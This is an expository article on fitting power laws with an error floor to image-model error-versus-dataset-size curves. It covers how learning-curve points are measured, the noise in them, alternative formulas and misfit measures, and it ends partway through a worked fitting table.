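# Fitting power laws to error versus dataset size in image models, and how far the fits can be extrapolated

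## Learning curves, power laws and the error floor

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of data or computation used to train it. Each point is a separately trained, or at least separately evaluated, model. If each training run is twice the size of the one before, the largest takes more computation than all the others combined. In image classifiers, error often falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data and then flattens towards some level above zero. Researchers fit a formula with that shape to the small runs and use it to predict the error of the large ones.

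Many papers on neural networks also use "learning curve" for the error of one model as its training proceeds. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call that plot a training curve and keep "learning curve" for the plot of error against training set size. The two look alike, but a training curve may flatten because the network has learned what it can from a fixed set of images, even though more images would still help.

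### How error is counted

Image classification means assigning a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs with hand-checked labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 1,000 categories. Each image has exactly one label, even if several objects are in view.

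Top-1 error is the share of test images on which the model's most confident guess differs from the label. Top-5 error counts a miss only when the label is absent from the model's five most confident guesses. The organisers of the annual ImageNet competition adopted the top-5 measure because a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the image alone does not determine which one the annotator chose. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the classification contest.

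A third measure, cross-entropy, takes the model's confidence into account. The model assigns a probability to every category, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, averaged over the test images. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 1,000 categories has a cross-entropy of about 6.9 and a top-1 error of 99.9%. A model that always assigns the correct label a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of about 0.69. Cross-entropy can therefore improve while the error rate stays the same, and a curve fitted to one measure does not apply to another.

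### Pretraining, and the private datasets

Most of the large image studies first train a network on a much bigger collection than ImageNet (pretraining), then test how useful the result is for ImageNet. One way to test this is fine-tuning, in which training continues on the ImageNet training set with all the network's weights free to change. Few-shot evaluation takes less computation. The network stays frozen and turns each image into a list of numbers (its features), and a simple classifier learns the categories from a few labelled images of each. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) used least-squares regression as the classifier in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the paper that introduced the Vision Transformer. The regression has an exact solution, so they could run it where fine-tuning would have taken too much computation.

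The choice of evaluation affects the curve. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained a model of nearly two billion parameters that reached a top-1 error of 9.55% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. With frozen features and ten labelled images per category, the same model's error was 15.14%. In both cases, the horizontal axis of a scaling plot would show the number of pretraining images, while the error is measured on a different dataset.

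ImageNet-21k and Google's private JFT sets recur as pretraining data. ImageNet-21k is the larger public parent of ImageNet, with about 14 million images in 21,000 categories. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes JFT-300M, which has 300 million images with 375 million labels from 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels from web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of them are wrong. JFT-3B, the successor to JFT-300M, has nearly three billion images and around 30,000 categories. Researchers outside Google cannot train on either JFT set, so they cannot add points to the curves measured on them.

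### The power law with a floor

The standard formula is

E(x) = a x^(-b) + c

where x is the amount of training data or compute and E is the error. The constant c is the error floor, the level that the fitted curve approaches as x grows without limit. The rest, a x^(-b), is the excess error. The exponent b sets how fast the excess shrinks, and a sets its overall size. (Many papers write the exponent with its minus sign, so their −0.3 is b = 0.3.)

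When c is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log E = log a − b log x. That is the equation of a straight line, so on a plot with two logarithmic axes the points line up with slope −b. A floor above zero bends the line. The slope at any point becomes −b(1 − c/E), which is close to −b while the error is far above the floor and shrinks towards zero as the error nears it. Take two invented curves, both with b = 0.3 and both starting from an error of 50% at one million images:

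| Training images | Error if c = 0 | Error if c = 10% | Local exponent since the row above, c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 50% | |
| 10 million | 25.1% | 30.0% | 0.22 |
| 100 million | 12.6% | 20.0% | 0.18 |
| 1 billion | 6.3% | 15.0% | 0.12 |

The local exponent is the log-log slope between two neighbouring points, with no floor subtracted. It equals the formula's exponent, 0.3, in every row when c is zero, but never reaches 0.3 when c is 10%. Extending a straight line through the last two points of the 10% column on log-log axes gives an error of 11.3% at ten billion images, whereas the formula gives 12.5%.

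With exponent b, multiplying the dataset size x by k multiplies the excess error by k^(-b), so halving the excess error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

| Exponent b | Cut in excess error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 19% | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 7% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.07 | 5% | about 20,000 times |

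Small differences in b therefore greatly change how much data is needed to reduce the error. The exponent also applies only to the excess error above the floor. On the invented curve with a 10% floor, the first doubling of the dataset cuts the excess by 19% but the total error by only 15%, from 50% to 42.5%.

The meaning of the error floor depends on the measure. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) explains that for cross-entropy, the floor is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that would remain for a model that knew the true distribution. Everything above it is modelling error. Zhai and colleagues point out that this interpretation does not apply to error rates, though they still take the flattening of the curve as a sign that performance on ImageNet has a ceiling. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found five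 wrong labels, which would add about a third of a percentage point to any model's error floor. Photographs with both a strawberry and an apple also add to top-1 error. The error of a network too small for its data will level off too, but a bigger network would reach a lower error. The fitted constant c may combine all of these effects, and *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that it does not measure the irreducible error at all.

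### From exponents of one half to exponents of one tenth

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described learning curves for memorised syllables in 1885. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft dropped by the same fraction with every doubling of cumulative output, which is a power law with c = 0. In the early 1990s, theorists using methods from statistical mechanics derived power laws for learning machines, mostly with exponents of 0.5 or 1. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, fitted a power law with a floor to classifiers of handwritten digits and found exponents between 0.5 and 1, within the range theory allowed. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured deep networks on translation, language, speech and images and found lower exponents, usually between 0.07 and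 0.35, although on ImageNet the exponent was 0.31 for top-1 error and 0.49 for top-5. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) reports a median of 0.495, close to the classical value, for older methods such as random forests and boosted trees. Simple theory has been slow to explain the lower exponents of deep networks. The toy model in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) produces power laws from almost any distribution of data, but mostly with an exponent of 1. The power law for deep networks therefore rests on observation, and Viering and Loog rated it no higher than "a good candidate" because the studies they reviewed had seldom tried other formulas on the same points.

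### Three regions

No power law can hold down to the smallest datasets. The invented curve with c = 0 exceeds 100% error somewhere below 100,000 images and gives more than 3,000% at a single image. Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing, and the curve is flat. On ImageNet, this region lasted until the training set had roughly 25 images per category. In the power-law region that follows, each added image reduces error by a predictable amount, and the log-log plot is straight. The curve then flattens again as it nears the error floor.

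This widely copied picture of the learning curve has less evidence for the error floor on its right than for the regions to its left. Hestness and colleagues saw the guessing region and the power-law region in real applications, but they had confirmed the floor only on toy problems, and none of their real applications had reached it. Zhai and colleagues later saw the error of image models flatten at the high end, though they plotted it against compute, not dataset size.

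The end of the guessing region also depends on how the network is tuned and initialised. Hestness and colleagues found badly tuned or badly initialised networks that stayed at guessing level on training sets large enough for power-law improvement. Points from such runs should be left out of the fit and not used as evidence about the data. The formula E(x) = a x^(-b) + c describes the power-law region and the floor but has no term for the guessing region, so anyone who fits it has to decide which of the runs on the smallest training sets to leave out.

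### What goes on the horizontal axis

Dataset size and images seen can each serve as x, and they are easy to confuse. Dataset size is the number of distinct training images. Images seen is the batch size (how many images the network processes in one training step) multiplied by the number of steps, so an image used four times counts four times. In the JFT-300M study, Sun and colleagues trained for 36 million steps with 32 images in each, or about 1.15 billion images seen. This was nearly four passes through 300 million distinct images, and it took two months on 50 graphics processors. The largest runs in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) used 12.8 billion samples drawn from a dataset of 1.4 billion, about nine passes. The paper limits its forecast for a larger run to the case of little repetition.

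Compute is the total amount of calculation done in training. It grows with the number of images processed and with the size of the network, since a larger network does more arithmetic per image. Google's papers often give it in TPUv3 core-days, the number of cores used on Google's TPUv3 chips multiplied by the days they ran. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest model took 2,500 core-days, equivalent to eight cores running for most of a year.

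An exponent means little unless we know which learning curve it describes. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, distinguishes the curve by sample size from the curve by number of training iterations, and works out when each is a power law and when it is exponential. An exponent of 0.3 against dataset size does not show how error will change with more passes over the same images.

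### Fitting, extrapolating and who relies on it

Fitting finds the values of a, b and c that bring the curve closest to the measured points. Extrapolating uses those values to predict the error at an x beyond the largest one in the fit. The extrapolation factor is the x of the prediction divided by the largest x in the fit. A fit to runs of up to 10 million images that predicts the error at 100 million has a factor of 10. A close fit does not guarantee a good prediction. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) found that the exponent that best matched the measured points could differ considerably from the one that best predicted larger runs.

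People extrapolate learning curves because the alternative is to pay for the large run. Teams that must buy labels use the curve to decide how many to collect and when to stop; Viering and Loog cite examples from medicine and machine translation. Laboratories use it to choose which model to give a long training run. Cortes and colleagues used it to decide whether to spend three weeks training a new digit-reading network on 60,000 images. A curve fitted to three smaller runs predicted that the new network would have less than half the error of the old one. They trained it, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

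Forecasters of AI progress also use fitted curves to estimate the data and hardware needed to reach a target error. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, asked experts what accuracy they would like in five applications, including image classification, and used the fitted curves to calculate the dataset sizes required. These were 33 to 971 times the size of the datasets then in use, and simple estimates put the training time at decades to centuries on the hardware of the time. They used a pure power law, with c set to zero, so any error floor near a target would have raised the data requirement or put the target out of reach. The extrapolations also extend well beyond the range in which fits held up in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which was a single order of magnitude. Beyond that range, predictions from independent sets of 128 small runs diverged, and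 the estimated floors varied most.

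## How the points on an image-model learning curve are measured

A fit of E(x) = a x^(-b) + c rests on a small number of points, and each point depends on experimental choices, most of which appear in the procedure used by Hestness and colleagues. They shuffle the training images and take subsets, each about twice as large as the last, that span two to three orders of magnitude in size. For each subset, they search for the network size and settings that work best. They score every trained network on one validation set that shares no images with any subset. A careless choice at any of these steps can bend the curve and distort the fitted b or c.

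### Drawing the subsets

Shuffling matters because image collections often come sorted. If the ImageNet files are in order of category, the first tenth of the list covers only about 100 of the 1,000 categories, and a network trained on it will get at least 90% of the test images wrong. Small random subsets can also leave out categories. A thousand images picked at random from ImageNet would miss roughly 370 categories, which picking one image from each category would avoid. These gaps raise the error only for small subsets, so the curve looks steeper than it should. Viering and Loog note that researchers often balance the categories in each subset (stratified sampling), which also reduces the variation between draws.

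Didyk, Yarish and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies and Impact of Learning Curve Estimation for CNN-Based Image Classification*, used nested subsets, each containing all the images in the previous one. An unusually helpful small subset therefore also affects the larger ones, and neighbouring points tend to be too high or too low together. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, split the data into separate parts. For example, they trained four classifiers on four different quarters of the data, which shows how much the error varies between draws. Only one training set is available at full size, so this variation can't be measured for the point closest to the extrapolated sizes.

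Near-duplicates also distort the image count. The plant photographs in Didyk and colleagues' study show each plant from several angles against a blue background, so a thousand of them contain less variety than a thousand unrelated pictures. Near copies of test images are a bigger problem, because larger pretraining sets are more likely to contain them, and they lower the error at the large end of the curve for reasons that have little to do with learning. Zhai and colleagues removed 927,000 near-duplicates of their evaluation images from JFT-3B.

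The sizes should also be far apart. Didyk and colleagues used small runs to predict which of several networks would do best on a full dataset. Ranking the networks at a single size can be misleading, as the best of 14 networks on 1,800 plant images came fifth on 90,000. With two sizes, their predictions were more accurate when the sizes were 1% and 14% of the full dataset than when they were closer together, and adding more sizes helped little. However, they ranked the networks using a power law with two constants. A power law with a floor has three, which two points cannot determine.

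### Tuning each size separately

Each run also needs hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the network's weights), the batch size and the number of steps. Viering and Loog warn against tuning these once and reusing them for every run, because the best values can depend strongly on the size of the training set. Tuning on the full dataset puts the small runs at a disadvantage and makes the curve too steep, while tuning on a small subset makes it too flat. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, point out that researchers seeking record results do most of their tuning at the largest scales, which would tend to steepen the published curves.

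Hestness and colleagues found large networks harder to train on large subsets, and the error in these runs drifted above the straight line followed by the smaller runs. Raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. In their language experiments, they searched harder for good settings when results departed from the line. This is a reasonable way to debug training, but it biases the results towards a straight line because runs already on the line get no extra search.

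Training length needs the same care. Ninety passes through all of ImageNet in batches of 256 images take about 450,000 steps, but with a subset of 1,000 images they take about 350, which is probably far too few. Hoiem and colleagues chose the initial learning rate on only one subset, but they used validation images to set a separate decay schedule for each subset size.

### The ImageNet experiment

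Hestness and colleagues ran their procedure on ImageNet with residual networks (ResNets), image networks built from blocks of layers with a shortcut past most blocks. Starting from the five standard versions, which have 18 to 152 layers, they varied the depth from 10 to 200 layers and multiplied the number of filters in each layer by factors from 0.0625 to 1.5. This gave networks of 89,000 to 121 million parameters (weights). The training subsets ranged from one image per category (0.08% of the training set) to 800 per category (62%). They trained the networks on cross-entropy, with random flips and changes of brightness and colour. They left out weight decay, a penalty on large weights that often helps a network generalise, because they wanted to find the smallest network able to memorise each subset.

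The guessing region ended at roughly 25 images per category. All three error measures followed a power law from there to 800 images per category, a span of five doublings. The fits set c to zero. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents.

| Measure | Fitted exponent b | Cut in error from doubling the data | Error remaining after five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | 0.309 | 19% | 34% |
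| Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 22% | 30% |
| Top-5 error | 0.488 | 29% | 18% |

The same family of networks and the same images thus gave three exponents, so an exponent depends on the measure as well as on the model and dataset. The difference between the top-1 and top-5 exponents is large enough to change a forecast. According to the fitted lines, halving the error takes about nine times as much data for top-1 and about four times as much for top-5. Top-1 error consists of the top-5 misses plus the images whose correct label the network ranks second to fifth. Since top-1 error fell more slowly than top-5 error, the number of images in that second group must have fallen more slowly still, proportionally. Some of them may be the photographs with several objects that add to the top-1 floor, and a fit with c = 0 would leave out that floor and give a lower exponent.

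The rule for counting an answer as correct can matter as much as which measure is used. In *How Much Data Is Needed to Train a Medical Image Deep Learning*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2015) trained a network to sort CT scans into six regions of the body. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right region a score above 95%. With five training images per region, accuracy was 8%, about half of what random guessing would achieve under the usual rule.

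Larger subsets also needed larger networks. On ImageNet, the size of the best network grew as the number of images to the power 0.573, so doubling the images required about 1.5 times as many parameters. Even the smallest subsets needed at least 3.4 million parameters.

### A fixed network or the best network at each size

Each point on the ImageNet curve comes from the best network at that subset size. A curve for one fixed network levels off sooner. Hestness and colleagues compared the two kinds of curve in German-to-English machine translation. They trained two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every subset. They repeated the runs with different random seeds (which determine the initial weights and the order of the data) and used the median run. A power law with a floor fitted both curves to within 0.6%, with exponents of 0.36 for the smaller network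 and 0.30 for the larger. The curve through the best network at each size kept falling for longer, with an exponent of about 0.128.

The exponents 0.36 and 0.30 describe how fast the error above each network's own floor shrinks, whereas 0.128 is the slope of the total error with no floor subtracted. On a curve with b = 0.36, the log-log slope of the total error falls to 0.128 when the floor makes up 64% of that error. The lower exponent for the best networks therefore does not mean that they gain less from data. Someone who must keep a small network, on a phone for example, needs the fixed-network curve, while someone who can enlarge the network as the data grows needs the curve of best networks.

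Zhai and colleagues pretrained two Vision Transformers, Ti/16 with 5.5 million parameters and L/16 with 303 million, for four million steps on each of several dataset sizes. Going from 30 million to three billion images lowered the ten-shot ImageNet error of Ti/16 from 48.4% to 47.9%, and that of L/16 from 32.8% to 18.5%. Measuring only Ti/16 would have shown almost no benefit from the extra images.

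### Which runs to fit

A large study produces many runs at each scale, good and bad, and the fit depends on which runs are included. A fit to all of them describes the average run, which depends on which experiments people happened to do. For example, fifty runs with a poor learning rate at one scale will raise the fitted error there.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) fits one formula to many runs, with error as a function of both network size and dataset size. Even a small network trained on a large dataset therefore contributes to the fit. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which builds on that work, reports an average misfit across all scales on ImageNet of less than 2% of the error. The method requires a fixed rule for how networks grow, and the fit describes only networks that follow that rule.

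The compute frontier is the lowest error reached at each compute budget, across all network sizes, dataset sizes and training lengths tried. Zhai and colleagues fitted their law to such a frontier. This removes runs that were too small or too long for their data, but if nobody tried a suitable network at some budget, the frontier is too high there. Because the frontier's horizontal axis is compute, its exponent is not the exponent for dataset size.

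Abnar and colleagues proposed fitting the curve to the upper edge of the points' convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around them. They gathered more than 4,800 image models that various researchers had trained for other purposes. They plotted each model's accuracy on a second task, such as ImageNet with a few labelled images per class, against its accuracy on the pretraining task. They fitted a power law with a floor to the errors, once using all the models and once using the upper edge of the hull, and tested both fits on held-out models with higher pretraining accuracy. The hull fit's prediction error was about ten times lower.

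The hull is justified on that plot because mixing two models can achieve any point on the straight line between them. Choosing one model or the other at random to answer each test image gives an accuracy on each task that is a weighted average of the two models' accuracies. This argument fails when dataset size is on the horizontal axis. Mixing a model trained on one million images with one trained on 100 million gives an intermediate error but still requires 100 million images. The tenfold improvement is good evidence for fitting the best runs, but it comes from a plot of one accuracy against another. Abnar and colleagues did not test the hull on curves of error against dataset size.

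### Why images seen cannot replace dataset size

When x is the number of images seen, a single long run passes through every value of x. But with a conventional schedule, the learning rate reaches zero only at the end, so the error measured partway through is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop there. Zhai and colleagues avoided this by keeping the learning rate fairly high for most of the run and branching off a short cooldown wherever they wanted a measurement. This gives measurements at many training lengths for little more compute than a single run. However, the measurements share most of their training, so random variation in the shared part affects all of them.

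Cooldowns do not solve the problem of repeated images. The table below shows Zhai and colleagues' results for the ten-shot ImageNet error of L/16, trained with 4,096 images per step. The last column gives the local exponent between 30 million and 300 million images.

| Training steps | Images seen | Error, 30 million images | Error, 300 million images | Error, 3 billion images | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
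| 20,000 | 82 million | 50.4% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 0.00 |
| 120,000 | 490 million | 30.7% | 28.6% | 28.5% | 0.03 |
| 400,000 | 1.6 billion | 27.8% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 0.08 |
| 4 million | 16.4 billion | 32.8% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 0.19 |
| Best length for each dataset | | 27.8% | 20.5% | 18.5% | 0.13 |

When the network is trained on 30 million images, its accuracy peaks at 72.2% after 400,000 steps, or about 55 passes through the data, and falls to 67.2% after four million steps, or nearly 550 passes. A curve of the form a x^(-b) + c with positive a and b always falls as x increases, so it cannot describe this network's error as a function of images seen. After 16.4 billion images seen, counting repeats, the error is 32.8% or 18.5%, depending on the number of distinct images.

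Training length also changes the exponent for dataset size. After 20,000 steps, the three errors are almost equal because the network has seen only 82 million images, leaving most of the larger datasets unused. Hestness and colleagues guard against this by counting only the data a model sees during a full training run. After four million steps, repetition hurts the model trained on the smallest dataset, which steepens the curve. Stopping each run at its best length gives an exponent of 0.13, between those at 20,000 and four million steps.

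### How noisy the points are

The size of the test set limits the precision of each measured error rate. For a network with a true error rate of 22%, the standard error on 50,000 test images is the square root of 0.22 × 0.78 / 50,000, or about 0.19 percentage points. With 5,000 images it would be 0.59 points. All the networks on a curve are tested on the same images, so they share much of this sampling error. A test set that happens to be hard raises the whole curve and its fitted floor more than it changes the slope.

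Training the same network again with a new seed also changes the result. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds were 0.4 to 0.5 points apart. Picard expects more variation between networks trained from scratch, since each network's fine-tuning runs all began from the same pretrained weights.

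Most of this variation between training runs is luck with particular test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same ResNet 1,000 times on ImageNet and estimated that its error on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.034 percentage points. Jordan also trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and split the test set in half. The top 25% of networks on one half beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points on the other.

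Jordan found larger differences between networks after very short training, and on test images unlike the training images. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, the standard deviation was 0.257 points. Both conditions can apply to points from pretraining studies. Zhai and colleagues trained L/16 for 20,000 steps on 300 million, one billion and three billion images. No image repeats in any of these runs, so the three should be equally good. Their accuracies were 49.7%, 50.6% and 49.7%. Three runs are too few to estimate the noise, but a difference of 0.9 points suggests that the noise is well above 0.1 points.

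The choice of training images also makes the measured error vary, mostly when the training set is small. Hoiem and colleagues model the variance of each measured error as a constant for the random seed, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, plus a term proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training images. Cho and colleagues trained ten networks at each of six training-set sizes and found that the spread narrowed as the set grew, except at the two smallest sizes, where the networks differed little because they all did badly.

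A few repeats give only a rough idea of the spread. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares three versions of a system on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions of ImageNet categories, with three seeds each. The average accuracies differed by less than 0.15 points, but the widest 95% interval for a difference ran from −1.8 to +1.7 points.

Reporting only the best of several runs biases the measured error downward. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of ten will look about 0.15 points better than a typical run. In Picard's experiments, the best of 50 seeds beat the average by 0.20 to 0.26 points. Small runs take less compute, so they tend to get more attempts, and the bias then lowers the error measured on small datasets and flattens the curve. Choosing the run on one set of images and scoring it on another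 removes the bias. Hestness and colleagues used separate sets for translation, but their general procedure chooses and scores runs on the same validation set.

On a test set as large as ImageNet's, poor tuning can distort the exponent far more than variation between seeds. If two dataset sizes differ by a factor of two and the error at the larger size is 22%, a standard deviation across seeds of 0.1 percentage points at each size makes the local exponent uncertain by a little under 0.01. If a badly chosen learning rate adds one percentage point to the error at the larger size, the local exponent falls by 0.06. When the sizes differ by a factor of ten, these figures drop to about 0.002 and 0.02. Repeating a badly tuned run with new seeds does not correct the exponent.

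## The formulas and the fitting procedure, step by step

Fitting a learning curve takes a formula, a measure of how far the curve is from the points (the misfit), and a fitting optimiser, the numerical method that finds the constants with the smallest misfit. Changing any of the three can change the fitted exponent and floor for the same points.

### Formulas for one curve

The pure power law, E = a x^(-b), has two constants, and adding the floor c makes three. In both formulas, E rises without limit as x shrinks, so neither covers the guessing region.

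Zhai and colleagues added a constant for the small end. Their smallest Vision Transformers did better than a power law predicts, because even a model with almost no training gets some images right. They shifted the horizontal axis:

E(x) = a (x + d)^(-b) + c

With the shift d, the error at x = 0 is finite and equals a d^(-b) + c. The excess error falls with a local exponent of b x/(x + d), which is half of b at x = d and 91% of b at x = 10d. For the invented curve with b = 0.3 and a 10% floor, a shift of about 67,000 images sets the error at x = 0 to 99.9%, the error of random guessing on ImageNet. The same shift lowers the error at one million images only from 50% to 49.2%.

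A similar-looking formula, E(x) = a (1/x + g)^b, behaves differently. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* lists this formula, which had been used in machine translation, as M3. The constant g sets a floor of a g^b. At small x, the formula is a pure power law with no upper limit. Near the floor, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/x for any b, so a curve that has fallen slowly over several orders of magnitude of x must flatten quickly as it approaches the floor.

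### M4 and its derivation

The same paper proposes a fourth formula, M4, which runs from the guessing level E0 down to the floor. The derivation starts by writing the error as a weighted average of the two:

E = [w/(1 + w)] E0 + [1/(1 + w)] c

Here w depends on x. It is very large for tiny training sets, which puts the error near E0, and shrinks to zero for huge ones, which puts it near c. Multiplying both sides by 1 + w and rearranging gives (E − c)/(E0 − E) = w. To obtain a power law at large x, the authors set w = a x^(-b). They then raise the denominator to a power k, which can be zero or more:

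(E − c)/(E0 − E)^k = a x^(-b)

With k = 0 the denominator is 1 and M4 becomes the power law with a floor. With k = 1 it is the weighted average again. For large x, the excess error is approximately

E − c ≈ (E0 − c)^k a x^(-b) − k (E0 − c)^(2k−1) a² x^(-2b)

The second term falls twice as steeply as the first on log-log axes, so the first eventually dominates and the curve becomes a power law with exponent b. For most values of k, E has no direct expression, so a computer has to solve the equation at each x. This is easy because E always falls as x grows.

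In M4, b is the exponent that the curve approaches at large dataset sizes. With k = 1, b = 0.3 and a 10% floor, the excess error falls with a local exponent of only 0.17 when the error is 50%. M4 therefore tends to need a larger b than the floor formula to fit the same points. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* found larger exponents with M4 on few-shot ImageNet curves, so exponents from the two formulas should not be compared with each other.

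The paper motivates M4 with a simulation in which the true floor is known. A simple classifier learned to separate points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, with 20% of the labels flipped at random, so no classifier could get below 20% error. The floor formula gave an accurate curve only when the fit excluded all points from before the power-law region, while M4 gave an accurate curve at every cut-off tested.

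### Curves with a change of slope

All the formulas so far fall steadily. Some measured curves change slope partway or even rise for a while, as in "double descent", where a larger model or training set temporarily does worse. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws end to end. With one break, their formula is

E(x) = a x^(-b₀) [1 + (x/t)^(1/f)]^(-b₁f) + c

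The excess error falls with exponent b₀ well below x = t, where the bracket is close to 1, and with exponent b₀ + b₁ well above it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. If b₁ is negative and larger in size than b₀, the error rises after the break. Setting b₀ = 0 and a = E0 − c gives a flat guessing region followed by a power law. Each further break multiplies the first term by another bracket and adds three constants.

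To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the points from the largest few runs available for fitting, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts the points set aside. Because those points influenced the choice, a held-out test of the fit must use larger runs that did not.

### Dataset size and model size together

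The joint formula in the thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, for n training images and m network parameters, starts from a sum:

s(n, m) = n^(-b) + g m^(-p) + q

If m stays fixed while n grows, the first term vanishes and the other two remain, so a small network levels off higher than a large one. The sum has no upper limit when n or m is tiny, so the thesis bends it towards the guessing level:

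E(n, m) = E0 s/√(s² + h²)

The error is close to E0 when s is much larger than h, and close to E0 s/h when s is much smaller than h. In the second case, the error is roughly the sum of two power laws and a floor of E0 q/h. The thesis presents the square-root form as a convenience with no theory behind it. The first term of s needs no coefficient because multiplying s and h by the same number leaves E unchanged.

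| Formula | Error at very small x | Error at very large x | Constants to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | No upper limit | 0 | 2 |
| Power law with a floor | No upper limit | c | 3 |
| M3, a (1/x + g)^b | No upper limit | a g^b | 3 |
| Shifted power law with a floor | a d^(-b) + c | c | 4 |
| M4 | E0 if k is above zero | c | 4, or 5 if E0 is fitted too |
| Power law with one break | No upper limit, or a + c if b₀ = 0 | c | 6 |
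| Joint formula, x = number of images | E0 | A level set by network size | 5 |

The number of constants matters when a curve has few points. The straight part of the ImageNet curve measured by Hestness and colleagues, for example, has only six. Fitting the floor formula, which has three constants, to those points leaves three degrees of freedom for detecting a bad fit. M4 has four constants and leaves two, and the one-break formula has six and leaves none. The joint formula has five constants and is fitted to 42 to 49 combinations of dataset and network size. The image curves used to test M4 plot error against images seen, so they have many more points, but points from the same training run are not independent.

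### Measuring the misfit

The simplest measure of misfit is the sum of squared differences between measured and predicted error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, uses it in its example. This sum gives the most influence to the points with the highest error, which come from the smallest runs. Using the logarithms of the measured and predicted errors instead gives the same percentage miss equal weight everywhere on the curve.

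The table compares two measured points that both lie 10% above the curve: 55% where the curve gives 50%, and 11% where it gives 10%.

| Quantity whose differences are squared | Contribution of the high-error point, relative to the low-error point |
|---|---|
| E | 25 times |
| log(1 + E), with E as a fraction | 13 times |
| log E | Equal |
| log(E − c), with c = 5% | One third |

Caballero and colleagues use log(1 + E) to avoid numerical problems when E is close to zero. They call this a squared log error, but for error rates written as fractions it behaves more like a squared error on E itself. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* uses log(E − c), which gives extra weight to the points nearest the floor. These points constrain c most, but they are also the most affected by noise. If the error is half a percentage point above the floor, seed noise of 0.1 points changes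 that gap by 20%.

Language-model studies mostly use the Huber loss on log E. If z is the difference between the logs of the predicted and measured values, the loss is z²/2 when |z| is at most a threshold δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) when |z| is larger. Large misses therefore count roughly in proportion to their size, so a single failed run pulls the curve less than it would with squared loss. With the usual δ of 0.001, almost every miss above 0.1% is in this linear range. A 10% miss then counts about 10 times as much as a 1% miss, instead of 100 times as much with squared loss. Seed noise of 0.1 percentage points at an error of 22% is already a miss of about 0.5%, so with this threshold an image fit comes close to minimising the sum of absolute log differences.

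The Huber loss suits fits to hundreds of runs, some of which have gone wrong. In a fit to six image points, the outlier may be the largest run, where the error is starting to level off toward its floor, and a Huber fit will tend to give that run less weight. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) report in *Ambiguous Fits* that log differences gave them better extrapolations than raw differences, but they call this anecdotal.

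### Fitting by scanning the floor

For one curve and the floor formula, a spreadsheet is enough. Once c has a value, log(E − c) = log a − b log x is a straight line, and ordinary regression finds a and b exactly. Only c needs a search:

1. Leave out the runs at guessing level.
2. List candidate floors from zero to just below the smallest measured error.
3. For each candidate, regress log(E − c) on log x. The slope is −b and the intercept is log a.
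4. Use the resulting a, b and c to predict the error at every point, and compute the misfit in log E.
5. Keep the candidate with the smallest misfit, then repeat with a finer list around it.

The next table applies this to four invented points, with errors of 50% at 1 million images, 30% at 10 million, 20% at 100 million and 15% at 1 billion.

| Candidate c | Fitted b | Typical miss in predicted error | Prediction at 10 billion images |
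|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 13% | 0.42 | 5.3% | 13.9% |

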